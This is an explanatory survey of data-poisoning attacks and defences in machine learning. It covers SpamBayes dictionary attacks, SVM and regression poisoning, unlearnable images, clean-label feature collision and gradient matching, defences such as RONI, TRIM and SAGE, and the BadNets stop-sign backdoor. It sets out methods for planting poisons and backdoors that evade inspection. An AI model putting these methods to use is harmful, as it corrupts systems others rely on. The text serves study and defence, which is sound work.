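For the rare word, the new score is 100 × 5 / (100 × 5 + 105 × 2). Five poison messages outweigh two legitimate ones but make little difference against sixty, so the attack works mostly through less common words, such as names, products and jargon. The scores of words that the attacker leaves out fall slightly, because *N<sub>s</sub>* has grown. For example, the score of a word in 20 spam and 20 legitimate messages falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

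SpamBayes then pulls the scores of words it has rarely seen towards a neutral value *x*. If *N*(*w*) training messages contain the word and *s* is the strength of the pull, the adjusted score is

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

With *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the rare word's score rises from 0.17 to 0.68 instead of from 0 to 0.70, so the adjustment gives little protection.

SpamBayes scores a whole message by combining the scores of up to 150 words with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent evidence. It uses the words with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. A legitimate message with 15 words like the rare one above and five like the common one scores almost 0 before the attack and about 0.59 afterwards, so five poison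 messages are enough to make it "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider this nearly as bad as labelling it spam, because users must either search a second folder or sort the doubtful mail themselves.

The scores of different words do not affect each other, and raising one word's score never lowers the score of a message. An attacker with no limit on message length therefore does best by including every word that could appear in the victim's mail.

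### What the attack did to SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues approximated this ideal message in two ways. One version contained the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and the other contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a set of Usenet newsgroup posts. They tested both on a public collection of 92,189 emails, drawing training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The Aspell version did less damage because a dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings.

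Barreno and colleagues later gave a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1 per cent poison:

| Attack | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

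The attack also makes the filter catch more spam, so an operator who only counts missed spam would think it had improved. But the filter blocks more legitimate mail, which users may not know they are missing.

The poisoning rate counts messages, so a rate of 1 per cent understates how much text the attacker adds. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2 per cent, the Usenet messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. The attacker had therefore written about 86 per cent of the text in the training set. A rule against training on extremely long messages would stop this version of the attack. The attacker could spread the word list over ten shorter messages, but would then need ten times as many messages to raise each word's count by the same amount.

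An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. In what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, the messages contain only words that the attacker expects in the target, such as the names of a competitor's staff and products. In their test, they added 300 such messages to a training set of 5,000 and targeted 20 randomly chosen emails. Guessing 30 per cent of a target's words was enough to change the classification of 60 per cent of the targets. The attack messages can be of normal length and need not affect the victim's other mail.

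Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that reset the two thresholds after each round of training. They reasoned that the dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. Legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when 1 per cent of the training mail was poisoned.

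### Moving one point to mislead a support vector machine

Against SpamBayes, the attacker can do no better than add more words. The effect of an input on a support vector machine (SVM) depends on where all the other training examples lie, so the attacker has to calculate. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), showed how to do this for a single added example *x<sub>c</sub>*. The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, and collects a separate validation set. The aim is to maximise *L*, the total hinge loss on that set of an SVM trained with the attack point included. This is the two-level problem with only one point to choose. The attacker solves it as follows:

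1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Calculate the direction in which a small movement of *x<sub>c</sub>* would increase *L* fastest, and move the point a short distance that way.
4. Retrain and repeat until *L* stops rising.

The third step is difficult because moving the point also changes the SVM. For an image with 784 pixels, testing each pixel separately would require 784 rounds of training per step. Biggio and colleagues avoided this by using the structure of a trained SVM, which has the form

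$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b$$

*K* is the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, and α*<sub>i</sub>* is the influence of training example *i*. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary have no influence. Examples inside the gap between the classes, or on the wrong side of the boundary, have the maximum influence *C*. Only examples exactly on the edge of the gap have an influence between 0 and *C*, and these satisfy *y<sub>i</sub> f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = 1.

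If the attack point moves by a tiny amount, the examples on the edge must stay on the edge, which gives one linear equation for each example. Solving these equations gives the change in every α*<sub>i</sub>* and in the constant *b*. The attacker can then calculate the slope of *L* for all pixels at once. The calculation holds only while no example enters or leaves the edge, so the attacker takes many tiny steps.

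The slope is also proportional to the attack point's influence, α*<sub>c</sub>*. If the point moves so far into the class named on its label that the SVM classifies it easily, α*<sub>c</sub>* drops to zero and the search stops. The point therefore does damage only while it fits its label poorly. With a linear kernel, the damage can grow without limit as the point moves away from the data, so Biggio and colleagues kept the point inside a box. This problem did not arise with the RBF kernel, which gives distant examples almost no similarity to any others.

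They tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show in detail, a single attack image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Each run began with an ordinary mislabelled image, which did much less harm, so most of the increase came from altering the image. The alterations also made the images look more like the digits they were falsely labelled as. The bottom of a 7 labelled "1" straightened, and the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder.

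Adding more attack images steadily raised the error further, although results varied widely between runs. One image in a training set of 101 is a poisoning rate of about 1 per cent, so these results do not show that a single image could do similar damage among tens of thousands.

The attack is also not purely feature poisoning, because the attacker chooses a false label before moving the input. Biggio and colleagues call the need to control labels an important practical limit, since users or other trusted people often supply them. The attacker also has to turn the calculated point into a real object, which is trivial for pixels but can be hard for an email, because the text has to produce the desired features.

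### Wrong doses from a poisoned regression

Many models predict a number instead of a class. Linear regression does this by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results, using the weights that minimise the average squared error on the training data. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted the gradient method to such models. The attacker can change a record's target value as well as its features, so their attacks combine feature poisoning with the numerical equivalent of label poisoning. The most effective poison records lay far from the regression line, often at the extremes of the permitted range.

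This pattern led to a much simpler attack. The attacker draws random records with roughly the same averages and correlations as the real data, rounds each feature to its minimum or maximum, and gives each record whichever extreme answer does more harm. On a set of house prices, this took about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took 337 seconds against one of the models. The simple attack was usually somewhat weaker, but it needs only summary statistics of the training data and the ability to query the model.

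One of the test datasets contained records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, from which a model called LASSO learned to predict the right dose. With 20 per cent of the training records poisoned, the optimised attack changed the predicted dose by at least 139 per cent for half of the patients and by at least 359 per cent for a tenth of them. With 8 per cent poisoned, the change for half of the patients was still 75 per cent. These predictions were made on stored records, and a doctor would presumably question a dose several times the usual one, though smaller errors would be harder to notice.

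### Training on the records that fit best

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which uses a trimmed loss. Suppose that *n* of the *N* training records are clean. TRIM searches for the *n* records that a single model can fit best:

$$\min_{\theta,\, I}\; \mathcal{L}(D^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

*D<sup>I</sup>* is the chosen subset of the data. Checking every subset would take far too long, so TRIM starts by fitting a model to *n* random records. It then measures the model's error on all *N* records, keeps the *n* with the smallest errors and fits the model again. It repeats these steps until the loss no longer changes.

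The average is again the simplest case. If the honest values are 9, 10, 10 and 11 and the attacker plants a 30, the ordinary average rises from 10 to 14. TRIM discards the 30 whichever four values it starts with, and returns 10. If the attacker plants 11.5 instead, TRIM may still return 10, but from some starting points it discards the honest 9, keeps the 11.5 and returns 10.625. That is slightly further from the honest average than the untrimmed result of 10.3. An attacker who stays close to the real data can therefore get past TRIM, but does far less damage than the 30 did to the ordinary average.

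Jagielski and colleagues proved that if there are α poisoned records for each clean one, the best subset gives a model whose average squared error, on at least a fraction 1 − α of the clean records, is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained on clean data. With one poisoned record for every five clean ones, that factor is 1.25. But TRIM may not find the best subset, and the clean records that the bound doesn't cover could all belong to an unusual group of patients. The builder also has to estimate how many records are poisoned.

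In the experiments, the error with TRIM was within 1 per cent of the unpoisoned model's error. Older methods for handling outliers did much worse, and one of them had more than three times the error of an undefended model on the house prices. Those methods look for unusual points, but many of the poison records resembled real data. However, the attacker had optimised the poison against an undefended model, so the tests do not show how TRIM would do against an attacker who expected it.

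### Small changes that teach a shortcut

All of these attacks use a limited number of examples, each of which has a large effect on the model. Another way to ruin a model is to leave the labels correct but change every training image very slightly, in a pattern that reveals its label. For instance, every cat picture might contain one faint texture and every dog picture another. A network can then reach high training accuracy by learning the textures instead of what cats and dogs look like. It does little better than guessing on ordinary photographs, which lack these textures. Researchers call the altered images "unlearnable".

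The shortcut works because it leaves the network with almost no error to correct. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient on the score of an example's correct class has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that class. Its size is 0.5 when *p* = 0.5, but only 0.001 once the texture has raised *p* to 0.999. Consistent with this, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that a network's weights changed very little when it trained on effective unlearnable images.

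An early method by Huang and colleagues (2021) alternates between training a network and adjusting the changes to the images to lower the network's loss further. This method makes the training images too easy to learn, whereas the SVM attacker searches for inputs that raise the loss. Li and colleagues keep to the usual limit of 8 steps out of 255 in the brightness of each pixel, a difference people can hardly see.

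Researchers mostly present unlearnable images as protection. People can alter photographs before posting them online, so that a company that trains a model on them without permission gets a useless model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) covers such protective uses and cites work on facial privacy. The technique is still model poisoning, but the "attacker" owns the images, and the model's developer may be using them without consent.

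### How well the protection lasts

The first difficulty for a person protecting their own images is that everyone else's remain clean. A model trained on the mixture may be accurate just because it learns from the clean images, so its accuracy alone does not show whether the protection worked. A better test compares it with a second model trained only on the clean images. If the two are equally accurate, the protected images contributed nothing. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that, by this test, existing methods protect less well when only part of the dataset is altered. The paper's new method did better at most of the proportions tested.

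In the same paper, altering only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, reduced accuracy on birds to nearly zero and left most of the other classes unaffected. This result is more encouraging for individuals, because in a face-recognition system where each person is a class, someone who altered all their photographs might get similar protection. Unaltered pictures posted by friends would weaken that protection.

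Pretraining is a more serious problem. Most work on unlearnable images assumed that the network starts with random weights, but developers often fine-tune a pretrained one instead. Such a network already has useful features and does not need the shortcut. Li and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on data protected by six existing methods. For one common network, ResNet-18, accuracy on clean test images was:

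| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84% | 56% | 91% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 62% | 56% | 38% |
| Best of the six existing methods | 23% | 34% | 38% |
| Li and colleagues' new method | 14% | 21% | 14% |

The method of Huang and colleagues gave practically no protection on CIFAR-100, but it still cut accuracy by more than half on the house numbers, so pretraining does not defeat every method on every dataset. Protection also depends on the network, and someone who posts a photograph cannot know which network a stranger will train on it. The method that held ResNet-18 to 23 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 held the larger ResNet-50 only to 71 per cent.

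The new method, BAIT, takes pretraining into account. It first trains a pretrained network to match altered images with their true labels, then adjusts the patterns to break that match. For example, a picture of a cat with the pattern for trucks should be classified as "truck", so the pattern must be strong enough to override what the network has already learned about cats. Li and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as chance level, which is roughly true for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where chance level is 1 per cent, the four networks in their main comparison still reached 21 to 28 per cent.

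A trainer who suspects protection can also try to remove the shortcut. Published countermeasures include compressing the images, which can destroy faint patterns, and altering them at random during training. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) is a recent addition. The trainer can also use adversarial training, which repeatedly adds small worst-case changes to the images so that the network cannot rely on faint details. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tests its own protected images against this method. The network reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, 21.5 per cent below training on the originals. It had clearly learned much of what the protection was supposed to hide, although the paper calls such a model largely unusable.

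The image owner is at a lasting disadvantage because nobody can update a photograph that others have already copied, while the trainer can store it and wait for a better countermeasure. Unlearnable images may make unauthorised training more expensive or less accurate for a while, but current evidence does not support relying on them for permanent protection.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

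One general defence against poisoned inputs is to test how each example affects the model before accepting it. Nelson and colleagues proposed a version for SpamBayes called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The defender trains one filter on a small set of trusted messages and another on the same set plus the candidate message. Both filters then classify a quiz set with known labels. If the second filter makes substantially more mistakes, the defender discards the candidate. Small training sets make the effect easier to detect, because a single message changes a filter trained on 20 or 100 messages more than one trained on 10,000.

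In the first test, each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly delivered emails by at least 6.8 on average, out of a quiz set of 50 messages. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary ones. Barreno and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, rejecting a message if its effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median for normal mail. RONI again caught all the dictionary messages, and the filter delivered 95 per cent of legitimate mail, compared with 47 per cent under the Usenet attack without RONI.

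RONI also rejected about 3 per cent of normal messages. When there was no attack, this reduced the share of legitimate mail delivered from 97 to 95 per cent, although the filter caught more spam. The bigger drawback was computing time, which rose about a hundredfold because every message required several extra rounds of training. Barreno and colleagues also warn that RONI may reject correctly labelled examples of a new type of spam because they resemble some legitimate mail.

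RONI misses most focused attack messages because each attack targets a single future email, and the quiz set probably contains nothing similar. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI removed only 25 per cent of the attack messages, and 79 per cent of the targets still failed to reach the inbox. A defender could add likely targets to the quiz set, but would have to guess which emails an attacker wants to block.

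RONI also misses poison that does little harm per example. With 100 messages in the quiz set, one test can't detect a change smaller than one percentage point. If 200 poison examples each lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, RONI would miss them all, but together they could lower accuracy by 10 points. Jagielski and colleagues found RONI ineffective against their regression attacks for this reason, and in one comparison the model's error was 18 per cent higher with RONI than with no defence. Their quiz sets could also contain poisoned records, in which case a clean record may look harmful because it conflicts with the poison.

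Unlearnable images would defeat RONI even more thoroughly if the quiz images came from the same altered collection. An altered cat picture helps a network classify other cat pictures with the same texture, so RONI would measure a positive effect and keep the picture. The defender would need quiz images from a clean source and would need to test altered images in large groups, because adding one picture to a training set of thousands hardly changes the result.

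## Feature poisoning that makes a network misread one image

Some attackers want a model to work normally except on one input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker needs it to pass one particular bag, and any other mistakes would attract attention.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) how to make a network misread an image without changing that image or any labels. Their attack, called feature collision, involves three images. The target is the one the attacker wants misread, such as a photograph of a fish. The base is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants as the answer, such as a dog. The poison is a copy of the base with small changes. It still looks like a dog, so an honest labeller calls it one.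 The attacker could post it online and wait for a program that collects training data to find it.

### Close to one image in pixels and to another in features

An image network processes pixels in layers. The last layer is usually a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The inputs to this classifier are the previous layer's outputs, called the image's features. InceptionV3, for example, computes 2,048 features, so each image is a point in a 2,048-dimensional feature space. Training tends to put images of the same class close together in this space, even if their pixels are very different.

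The reverse can also happen, because a small change to the pixels can move an image a long way in feature space. If *f*(*x*) stands for the features of image *x*, *t* for the target and *b* for the base, the attacker looks for the poison

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base's, and β sets how strictly. The attacker starts from the base and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the features closer to the target's, then moves the pixels part of the way back toward the base.

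Suppose an image has only two pixels, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the network computes one feature, *x*<sub>1</sub> + 10*x*<sub>2</sub>:

| Image | Pixels | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Base (dog) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Target (fish) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Poison | (1, 0.4) | 5 |

The poison has the same feature as the target but is only 0.4 from the base in pixel values. Matching the target's feature by changing the first pixel alone would take a shift of 4. Minimising the formula with β = 1 gives almost the same poison, (1.04, 0.39), with a feature of 4.96. Real images have thousands of pixels, and the attacker uses the network's gradient to find which combination of small changes has the most effect.

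The attacker has to know *f* but not the victim's training data. An attacker could plausibly know *f* because many developers start from the same public networks. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* cites work in which an attacker collects many standard models and makes poisons that collide with the target in all of them.

### How a correct label does the damage

Suppose dogs have feature values around 1 and fish around 5, and a classifier trained on clean data predicts "fish" for values above 3. It would predict "fish" for the poison, which has a value of 5. Because the poison is labelled "dog", training treats this prediction as an error and moves the boundary until the classifier predicts "dog" for a value of 5. The target also has a value of 5, so the classifier now predicts "dog" for it too. If the labeller had mistaken the poison for a fish, the prediction would have matched the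 label and the boundary would hardly have moved.

This shift would make a classifier with only one feature misclassify many other fish, but with 2,048 features the boundary can tilt to put the poison and the target on the same side while leaving nearly all other fish on the correct side.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this by freezing every layer of InceptionV3 except the last, which they trained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding a single poison image each time. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6 per cent in the wrong answer. The boundary tilted by 23 degrees on average. Accuracy on the test images was 99.5 per cent without poison and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4. The attack also succeeded every time when each pixel could change by at most 2 steps out of 255.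 An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57 per cent of the time on the same task.

The attack's 100 per cent success rate depended on the small training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues caution that this success rate is not generally possible. With more data, the classifier may leave the poison on the wrong side of the decision boundary, in which case the attack fails.

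### Why training every layer makes the attack harder

A developer who trains only the last layer leaves the features exactly as the attacker calculated them. If the developer trains all the layers, the network can also fit the poison by changing its features. In the two-pixel example, it can reduce the weight on the second pixel from 10 to 0, which lowers the poison's feature to 1, a value that matches its label, and leaves the target's at 5. The attack is harder still if the developer trains from scratch, because the network starts from random weights and nobody knows in advance what features it will learn.

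Shafahi and colleagues observed this correction in a small version of AlexNet, an older image network. They started from weights already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained all the layers for ten more passes through the data. A single poison failed because the earlier layers changed and moved it back among the other images of its class, while the boundary hardly changed.

To get round this, they made 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30 per cent opacity. In the two-pixel example, blending moves the base from (1, 0) to (2.2, 0), so the poison stays closer to the target even if the network ignores the second pixel. The attack then made the network misread birds as dogs about 60 per cent of the time. It made the network misread airplanes as frogs 53 per cent of the time for random targets, and 70 per cent of the time for the 50 airplanes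 that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. The changes to the frog pictures were sometimes visible. The network's accuracy before the attack was 74.5 per cent, which is low by later standards.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision often fails if the victim uses a different network from the attacker, because the poison and the target no longer have the same features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore placed several poisons around the target in feature space, as the corners of a shape called a convex polytope. A linear classifier's score for any point inside the polytope is a weighted average of its scores for the corners. If the classifier assigns all the corners to one class, it must assign the target to that class too.

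For example, suppose two poisons labelled "dog" have features of 4 and 6. A linear classifier that gets both right will also classify a target at 5 as a dog, and would still do so if the victim's network put the target at 5.5. The poisons therefore no longer have to match the target exactly, and they show fewer visible traces of it. When Zhu and colleagues used feature collision to disguise a fish as a hook, one hook picture showed a fish's tail and another showed almost a whole fish.

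The main test of the polytope attack used five altered images of ships to make a network misread an image of a frog. The victim trained the last layer of a network on 500 images, including the five poisons, and the attacker had 18 substitute networks to practise on. The polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight victim networks, while feature collision never succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time. When the victim retrained every layer, the basic polytope attack almost always failed. A version that surrounded the target in several layers at once succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, but only if the attacker had practised on the same type of network.

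Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the target often ended up near the edge of the polytope, where a small difference between networks could put it outside. They required the target's features to equal the plain average of the poisons' features, which keeps the target in the middle. When the victim retrained every layer, the best version of their attack raised the success rate by 26.75 percentage points on average. The attack was also 12 times faster because the attacker no longer had to search for the right weights.

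### Matching the direction of training

Both polytope attacks assume that the victim starts from a pretrained network. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. The attack approximates the two-level problem directly by simulating several training steps and adjusting the poisons to change the result. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million images, with MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one of their graphics processors, compared with less than four hours for their own method.

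Their method, gradient matching, starts from what the attacker would do without restrictions, which is to add the target to the training set with a false label. Let *g<sub>t</sub>* be the gradient of the loss on that mislabelled target. The attacker cannot add it, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient *g<sub>p</sub>* points the same way. A small training step of size α along the poisons' gradient then changes the loss on the mislabelled target by approximately

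$$-\alpha\, g_t \cdot g_p$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this is negative, so learning the poisons also teaches the network the false answer. The attacker minimises 1 − cos(*g<sub>t</sub>*, *g<sub>p</sub>*), calculating both gradients on one pretrained network. The victim's network will have different weights, so success depends on the gradients also aligning there. Geiping and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and was negative on clean data.

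They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. They used ten random targets and trained eight new networks for each:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% |
| *MetaPoison* | 42.5% |
| Bullseye polytope | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 1.25% |

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 80 per cent of the time when it altered 0.05 per cent of the images by up to 8 steps per pixel. It was less reliable against Google's Cloud AutoML, whose models the attackers could not inspect. Even with changes of up to 32 steps, the false answer ranked first in only one of five runs, though it was in the top five in all of them.

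### Who could notice

Auditing the labels does not reveal these poisons, because the labels are correct. Inspecting the images does not help much either. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86 per cent of the poisons with altered features and intact labels. Some poisons are easier to spot. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, show a feature-collision "cat" that is no longer recognisable.

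Software can look for collisions in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each training image's label with those of its nearest neighbours and removes the image if they disagree. In the two-pixel example, the poison is labelled "dog" but its neighbours are fish, so it would be removed. The paper reports detecting 99 per cent of feature-collision and convex-polytope poisons. However, Aghakhani and colleagues found that this defence had to discard 5 per cent of the training data to stop the bullseye attack completely, when only 1 per cent was poisoned. Like the nearest-neighbour cleaning of flipped labels, it can also fail if the poisons outnumber the genuine images of the target's class. Gradient matching evades this defence because its poisons do not collide with the target. Geiping and colleagues found that filters did little better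 than guessing against it.

As with a few targeted label flips, monitoring accuracy and inspecting the trained model do not reveal the attack, because the failure appears only when someone gives the model the target image. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of each example, can prevent the attack but greatly reduces accuracy. Geiping and colleagues could get the success rate of gradient matching below 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 only by losing more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

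### Whether one wrong answer lowers performance

This kind of attack barely lowers a network's test accuracy. In the dog and fish experiment, accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two of the 1,099 test images. Under NIST's taxonomy, the attack would count as an integrity violation, not an availability attack.

Average accuracy counts every input equally, but the attacker has chosen one where an error is valuable. Suppose a luggage scanner makes random errors on 0.5 per cent of bags, so a smuggler has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting a particular bag through. A poisoning attack that works 80 per cent of the time raises that chance to 80 per cent, yet hardly changes the scanner's overall accuracy. The scanner is now much less reliable for anyone who needs it to stop that bag, so it makes sense to count the attack as a loss of performance, although only the attack success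 rate can measure it.

The smuggler would be less likely to succeed in practice, because the scanner may not take exactly the picture the attacker planned for. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision worked only 7 per cent of the time when they flipped the target image left to right. Aghakhani and colleagues partly solved this problem by using photographs of the same car from five angles to make the poisons. The attack then succeeded on about half of the pictures from other angles, 16 percentage points more than with a single photograph.

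### Cleaning the data with 22 verified examples

SAGE, a defence that Han and colleagues published in October 2026, uses confirmed poisons to look for the rest. Many earlier defences rely on 100 to 10,000 images known to be clean. On CIFAR-10, SAGE needs only 22 verified images, 20 of them clean (two from each class) and two poisoned.

Training a classifier on 22 images would overfit badly, so SAGE does not train on them at all. Han and colleagues first train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. The defender then uses this network to measure the similarity *s<sub>j</sub>* between a suspect image and each verified image *j*, and calculates

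$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. This is a vote in which more similar images count for more, and τ sets how much more. The defender removes the suspect if the result is at least 0.5. Because there are ten times as many clean images as poisons, the suspect has to be clearly closer to the poisons. With τ = 13, one of the values Han and colleagues report, the gap in similarity must be about 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, assuming equal similarity within each group.

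They tested three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among 50,000 training images. The ranges below cover three limits on the pixel changes, with 20 trials for each:

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with SAGE | Poisons found | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 | 769–995 |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 | 832–858 |
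| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 | 827–897 |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons while removing at most 2 per cent of the data, although a third to a half of the images it removed were clean. EPIC, an earlier defence that needs no verified images, removed over 19,000 images for similar results against gradient matching. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, but removing them still cut the success rate of the bullseye attack from 30 to 10 per cent. SAGE was less effective against four attacks with correctly labelled backdoor examples, which still succeeded 13 to 46 per cent of the time.

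The success rates are weaker evidence than the number of poisons found. No successes in 20 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. In the gradient-matching test with the smallest pixel changes, the nearest-neighbour defence removed only about 200 images and found 19 of the 500 poisons. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 75 to 10 per cent, and accuracy fell by about 5 points, as it did with SAGE. Removing so few images is unlikely to explain either change. The networks may have been trained differently after cleaning, which would also partly explain SAGE's success rates.

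SAGE also requires someone to find the first two poisons. If 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, an expert who never misses a poison must check about 200 random images on average to find two. One who misses 86 per cent of poisons, like the annotators in Zeng's test, would have to check about 1,400. A defender who already suspected the right class, where a tenth of the images were poisoned, would need a tenth as many checks. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed at least six times as many clean images.

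Han and colleagues assume that the expert is right about the verified images, and did not test what happens if a poison ends up among the clean ones. They also warn that SAGE may work less well on images unlike those in CIFAR-100, such as medical scans. The main assumption is that poisons resemble each other. An attacker who knew about SAGE could make the poisons more varied, though this might weaken the attack. They have not yet tested SAGE against such an attacker.

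## A backdoor in a street-sign classifier

A backdoor makes a network misclassify any input to which the attacker adds the trigger, whereas feature collision affects only one image that the attacker picked in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier that usually recognised stop signs but classified them as speed-limit signs if they had a certain sticker on them. A self-driving car that relied on this classifier might cross a junction without stopping.

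The attacker is a contractor who trains the network for a customer. The customer chose the network's design, so the contractor cannot add a separate sticker detector and has to train the same network to recognise both signs and stickers.

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the stop signs, pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. They did this separately for three stickers:

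| Sticker used in training | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed for two of the stickers, so the customer's test would not reveal those backdoors. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell with all three stickers, by 12 percentage points for the bomb. A customer who checked each class separately might notice the drop, but only by comparing the results with those of a model without the backdoor, and customers who outsource training usually don't have one.

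The sticker covers part of the sign, so even a model without the backdoor might make more mistakes on these images. Gu and colleagues tested this with the yellow square and found that such a model still classified 81 per cent of the altered stop signs correctly, so covering part of the sign explains only a small part of the 90 per cent success rate. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, although one photograph is little evidence of how the attack would work at other distances, at other angles or in other weather.

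### Why the network learns the sticker

A classifier with only two weights is enough to show why this works. Let *u* be +1 for a sign that looks like a speed-limit sign and −1 for one that looks like a stop sign. Let *t* be 1 if the sign has the sticker and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes a score *s* = *au* + *bt* and gives "speed limit" a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). Suppose it has already learned the clean signs, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, and then trains on the poisoned ones too:

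| Image | Score | Probability of "speed limit" with *b* = 0 | Probability of "speed limit" with *b* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | *a* | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Stop sign | −*a* | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Stop sign with sticker | −*a* + *b* | 1.8% | 98.2% |

At first, the classifier is almost certain that the stop sign with the sticker is a stop sign. The image is labeled "speed limit", so the error is large. Training can reduce it by lowering *a* or raising *b*. Lowering *a* would make the classifier less certain about every clean sign, so training on the clean images raises *a* again. The clean images do not affect *b*, because *t* is 0 for all of them. Training therefore raises *b* until the sticker outweighs the shape of the sign, and the predictions for clean signs stay the same.

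Learning the sticker is the quickest way for the network to reduce its error on all the poisoned images, because the sticker is the same in each one. With 100 poisoned images, the weight on the sticker gets 100 pushes in the same direction. A large network could instead memorise each image by its other details, such as a tree behind the sign, but these vary, so the weight on any one tree would get only one push.

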